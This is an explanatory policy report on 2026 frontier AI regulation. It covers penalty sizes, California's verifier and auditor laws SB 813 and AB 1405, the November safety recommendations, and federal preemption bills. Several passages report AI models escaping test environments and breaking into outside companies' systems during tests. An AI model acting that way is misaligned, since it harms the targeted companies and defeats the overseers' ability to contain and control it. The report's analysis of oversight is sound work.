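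The Hugging Face incident exposed the same gap in Europe. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The outside investigations that took place were voluntary and limited. GovAI adds that the public learned about the recent incidents from researchers, companies that had been attacked, government testers and AI developers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

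More precise duties would help investigators, who need something definite to compare with the evidence. But the missing rules are mostly about evidence, such as how long to keep logs and who may read them. These are much easier to write than a definition of acceptable risk. A legislature could require companies to preserve evidence without first deciding how dangerous a model is.

### Whether the penalty is large enough

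The table shows what the maximum penalties would mean for a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, or about $110 million a day. For SB 1047, it assumes the company spent $1 billion on computing to train the model.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of yearly revenue | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| Amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, later violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
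| Original RAISE Act, later violation | $30 million | 0.075% | Under 7 hours |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 0.25% | 22 hours |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The EU's maximum fine is 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation, which Skadden puts at $1 million. An actual fine could be far smaller, because the Commission has to consider how serious a violation was and how long it lasted.

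Suppose that following its framework would delay Alder's release by two weeks and cost it $50 million in profit. One $1 million penalty would not deter Alder even if it was certain to be caught. To match the lost profit, the state would have to prove 50 violations and win the maximum penalty for each. Under EU law, if Alder expected any fine to be the full $1.2 billion, the expected fine would exceed the lost profit if the chance of paying it was above about 4 percent. A large penalty can therefore partly make up for weak detection.

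Publicity from a lawsuit might worry Alder more than the fine. But reputational harm is an unreliable substitute for a penalty, because it matters least to a company that gets little public attention or whose customers care mainly about price.

A larger penalty also makes vague wording more harmful. If Alder cannot tell whether a cutoff of two or four networks is acceptable, a possible fine of $1.2 billion might lead it to set the cutoff at one, or to withhold the model from hospitals and utilities that need it to find flaws in their own systems. The EU reduces this danger by requiring the Commission to show intent or negligence before it imposes a fine. SB 53 needs this protection less because its penalties are small and companies choose most of their own commitments. California could raise the penalties for missing reports, false test results and broken numerical promises without making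 the problem much worse, because a company can tell fairly easily whether it has committed any of these violations.

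## June to December 2026: Proposals for government-set standards and federal law

California, New York and Illinois let developers write their own safety limits, and only Illinois will require them to hire an auditor. In the second half of 2026, California and federal officials proposed that government set the limits, license the auditors or block dangerous releases. Several of the federal proposals would also override state law, which shifted the debate from how strict the rules should be to who may write them.

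### California's November recommendations

In September, after the summer's break-ins, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the "kill switch". Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised the state as outside experts. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has argued for years that governments should license private regulators for AI. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that one early idea was to embed independent verifiers inside AI companies.

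The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out the main recommendations, which have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them.

The largest change is that the state would write baseline standards for AI companies to follow. If those standards covered Alder's practice networks, the state would decide whether the cutoff should be two or ten. The summary gives no limit for any particular danger and does not specify whether the standards would be precise rules or general aims. It applies them to "all AI companies". Read literally, that includes a three-person firm that builds a scheduling tool on someone else's model, as well as Birch, the invented startup with a powerful model and little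 revenue, which current law barely covers. The legislature could cover Birch and exclude the scheduling firm by applying the standards to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Testing before deployment makes sense, because the models that broke into other companies in 2026 did so during tests. But the summary does not explain who would pay the testers, how often they could interrupt a training run, or what would happen if a model failed a test partway through training.

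Under the third recommendation, developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would have let developers describe in their own plans when to shut a model down. The summary does not define an emergency, name the official who could declare one, or explain how a company could contest an order. A mistaken order could do harm, because a hospital or utility that relied on the model would lose it without warning.

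The state would also expand incident reporting, but the summary does not list the new incidents. The most likely additions are thefts of model weights and losses of control in which nobody is hurt, which SB 53 leaves out.

The most novel recommendation is a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. If each model could quickly build a better one, the newest might cross a dangerous threshold before anyone had tested for it. The summary does not specify what the cap would measure. The state might limit the computing power that AI agents use for research, or how much a model may improve between outside tests. "Without human input" would be a poor legal test, because a company could avoid the cap by having one employee approve each design without reading it.

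The summary supports all the recommendations by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. These incidents are good evidence for the recommendations on containment and reporting but weaker evidence for the cap, because breaking into another company's systems is different from designing a successor.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. But an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

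### How SB 813 would designate verifiers

California already has part of a system for outside checks under two bills that became law on September 9: SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In his order, Newsom told agencies to speed up work on both.

SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for designation. The agency must first convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

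Cedar then applies, describing its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency considers whether Cedar has enough technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Cedar may charge those companies a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result.

Once designated, Cedar can offer its services to Alder, but Alder can refuse because the law expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier. Senator Jerry McNerney calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". If Alder accepts, Cedar tests the model and reaches its own view of the risk. Each year, Cedar must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding, but it does not have to report what it found at Alder.

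The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. The grounds it must consider include false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because a verifier may hold information about a model's weaknesses that an attacker would want.

### How AB 1405 would register auditors

AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include an audit of whether Alder follows its published framework, since SB 53 makes that framework binding, but probably not a test of whether Alder's model can break into a network.

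According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open its register by January 1, 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. To register, Cedar must list the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

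Cedar must then follow widely recognized industry standards for the audit, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Its report to Alder must describe the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and propose fixes for any deficiencies where appropriate. It must also disclose what Cedar could not examine, such as the logs from Alder's second round of tests if Alder withheld them. Cedar must keep the supporting records for ten years, which would help investigators if something later went wrong.

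Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor through the state's website. The agency may investigate, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

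The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require Alder to publish it or send it to the state, so Alder could keep a bad report private unless another law required disclosure. The two laws would fit well with the November recommendations because they provide the people and procedures that mandatory testing would need, but on their own they mainly help companies that already want an outside opinion.

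### Why governments want outside verification

The basic case is that outsiders cannot see inside the company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, illustrates this with a much older program, a flight-booking system that American Airlines built and let other airlines use. Travel agents who used the system could not see how it ranked flights. An audit found that it put American's own flights at the top of searches even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this as the competitive reason for building the system.

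Anthropic has also changed its position. In 2024, it thought that some outside testing would eventually become a legal requirement, but that nobody yet knew what standards to use. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules modeled on aviation regulation. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

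Anthropic's accompanying proposal gives evaluators more freedom than AB 1405 does. They would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review that includes any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate. Customers, journalists and courts could use a published disagreement even if the state had no power to act on it.

### Objections about independence and competence

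An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. SB 813 bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but Cedar will still want Alder to hire it again next year. If Alder pays $2 million a year and Cedar hopes to keep the contract for five years, a harsh report puts up to $10 million of Cedar's income at risk.

A field experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more honest. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then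 cut their pollution. Anthropic's proposal includes pooled funding for evaluators, but SB 813 does not. Neither California law assigns auditors to companies.

AB 1405 also loosened its limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so one of Cedar's staff could apply to Alder as soon as the audit ends. A long ban might discourage people from becoming auditors in a field with few experts, but the law could have kept a shorter one.

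In a letter on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures and rules of conduct. This is a good reason to phase in mandatory audits but a poor reason to avoid them indefinitely, because few firms will train auditors until audits are mandatory.

The Chamber also objected to a seven-member commission that an earlier version of SB 813 would have created to write AI safety standards. It argued that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The legislature removed the commission and gave a narrower job to an existing agency, advised by working groups. Under the final law, the agency sets criteria for verifiers but does not write safety limits for models. The November recommendations would bring such limits back into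 consideration, and the Chamber's concern about who has the expertise to write them would apply again.

Cost could further reduce the number of auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the register. The final law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 50 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $100,000. A small nonprofit that specializes in testing models might be unable to afford that, though a large accounting firm easily could.

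### Whether an audit should protect a company in court

An early version of SB 813 made voluntary certification an affirmative defense, so a developer could defeat an injury claim by proving that its model was certified when the injury happened. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law has neither provision. A court may consider a company's audit under a recognized standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

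Supporters of a legal shield can argue that a voluntary system needs an incentive. Alder gains little from inviting an audit by Cedar if a good report won't help it in court, and a bad report might become evidence that Alder knew about a problem. But a full defense would leave people injured by a model to bear the losses from Cedar's mistakes, and it would encourage developers to look for the most lenient verifier. The final wording is the better compromise, because a thorough audit can still help Alder show that it was careful. If audits were mandatory, developers wouldn't need a reward for agreeing to them.

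### The executive order against state laws

While California was adding requirements, the federal government was trying to limit them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. After the moratorium failed, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

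The order also called for a legislative proposal to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. Trump needed Congress for this because a president cannot override a state law by order. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes can do that.

Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

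### The House drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Four colleagues from both parties joined them, including Scott Peters, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The 269-page draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would require large developers to publish frameworks, as SB 53 does. It used SB 53's revenue threshold and its casualty and damage figures for a catastrophe.

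Penalties under the draft could reach $1 million a day, so a violation lasting 50 days could cost Alder $50 million. California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federal proposal would also require large developers to retain a verifier twice a year, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The verifier would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its framework was adequate. It would apparently have to decide, for example, whether a cutoff of ten networks is too high, which Illinois auditors do not have to do. The center would review the results and could refer problems to the attorney general.

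In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use or deploy the models. Trahan's office says in a document that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

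The line between development and deployment would be hard to draw. California's proposed cap on self-improvement clearly concerns development. An emergency order to turn off a model that customers already use looks more like a rule about deployment. Baseline standards could concern both. California's nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI might survive, since nuisance law applies to everyone, not just AI companies. But OpenAI could argue that a court order changing how it tests models would have the same effect as a state rule on development.

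On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among the cosponsors. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would give developers duties that depend on their size, including risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors want uniform national standards rather than regulations that differ by state, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

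The Hugging Face attack soon prompted calls for changes. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders on September 16. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

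### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators were considering a more demanding bill but had not published a text. Three senators led the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the terms.

The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This would restore much of what California lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. However, "with the goal of" could be a weaker standard than reasonable care, because a company could sincerely pursue the goal and still be careless.

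The government could also block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike a licensing system, the draft would apparently let a company release a model unless the government blocked it, so officials would need to learn about dangerous models before their release.

The effect would also depend on whether a block stayed in force during the lawsuit. If it did, the government could delay a model for months even if it eventually lost the case. Otherwise, the company could publish an open model's weights before the judge ruled, and nobody could retrieve them afterward.

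The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would override state AI laws, and the aides and others told Reuters that the extent of the override was also under discussion.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
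| SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | The state sets criteria for auditors, and developers keep their own safety limits | An auditor, if the developer hires one | The developer | Adds to SB 53 |
| California's November recommendations | The state | Independent testers at every stage | The state could order an emergency shutdown | Would strengthen state law |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers write frameworks, and a federal center sets standards for verifiers | A licensed verifier, twice a year | No blocking power reported | Overrides laws on development for three years |
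| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets uniform duties, with risk frameworks from developers | Independent auditors | No blocking power reported | Aims to replace the state patchwork |
| Senate draft | Congress, through a duty of care | Still in dispute | The federal government, subject to a court challenge | Overrides state AI laws |

### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of preemption usually argue that developers should not have to follow 50 different state laws. TechNet made this argument against SB 813. It pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that states might adopt technically incompatible "best practices."

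So far, the frontier safety laws give this argument limited support, because a company can handle most of the differences between them by following the strictest version of each duty. The problem would grow if several states wrote their own technical standards. Alder might have to run one set of network tests for California and another for New York, even though both measured the same ability. The extra tests would take time and money, but Alder could still comply with both states' rules.

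Expertise is a better argument for a national rule, because no state can match the classified information that federal agencies hold about weapons and the groups trying to build them. Aviation is a poor precedent for state standards because the federal government certifies aircraft. Trahan's office similarly says that transparency and auditing standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level".

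Supporters of state action mainly doubt that Congress will keep the rules up to date. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make the current minimum requirements the maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should provide at least as much protection as it preempts.

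A floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, as the federal minimum wage does, while a ceiling stops them from going further. Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor, and House plans from November would also keep stronger state laws.

The June draft would initially benefit California by adding audits and larger penalties, but the state would lose its freedom to respond to new dangers in how companies develop models for three years. AI can change a lot in that time, as the rapid progress in the UK's cyber tests during 2026 showed. A federal floor would let states add stricter rules while giving every state the same minimum protection, though developers would have to duplicate some work. A federal ceiling would be easier to defend if the law also let a federal agency raise the standards without waiting for Congress.

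### After the midterms

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but thinks the Democrats' win could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda, which could help Democrats who want stronger duties or less preemption.

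They will still need Republican support. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house. Trump has asked Congress to preempt state laws, so a compromise might pair a duty of care or mandatory audits with limited preemption. Developers would have more reason to want such a deal if California enacted its November recommendations first.

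The states can act without waiting for those negotiations. New York's law takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins, and Becerra becomes governor of California on January 4.
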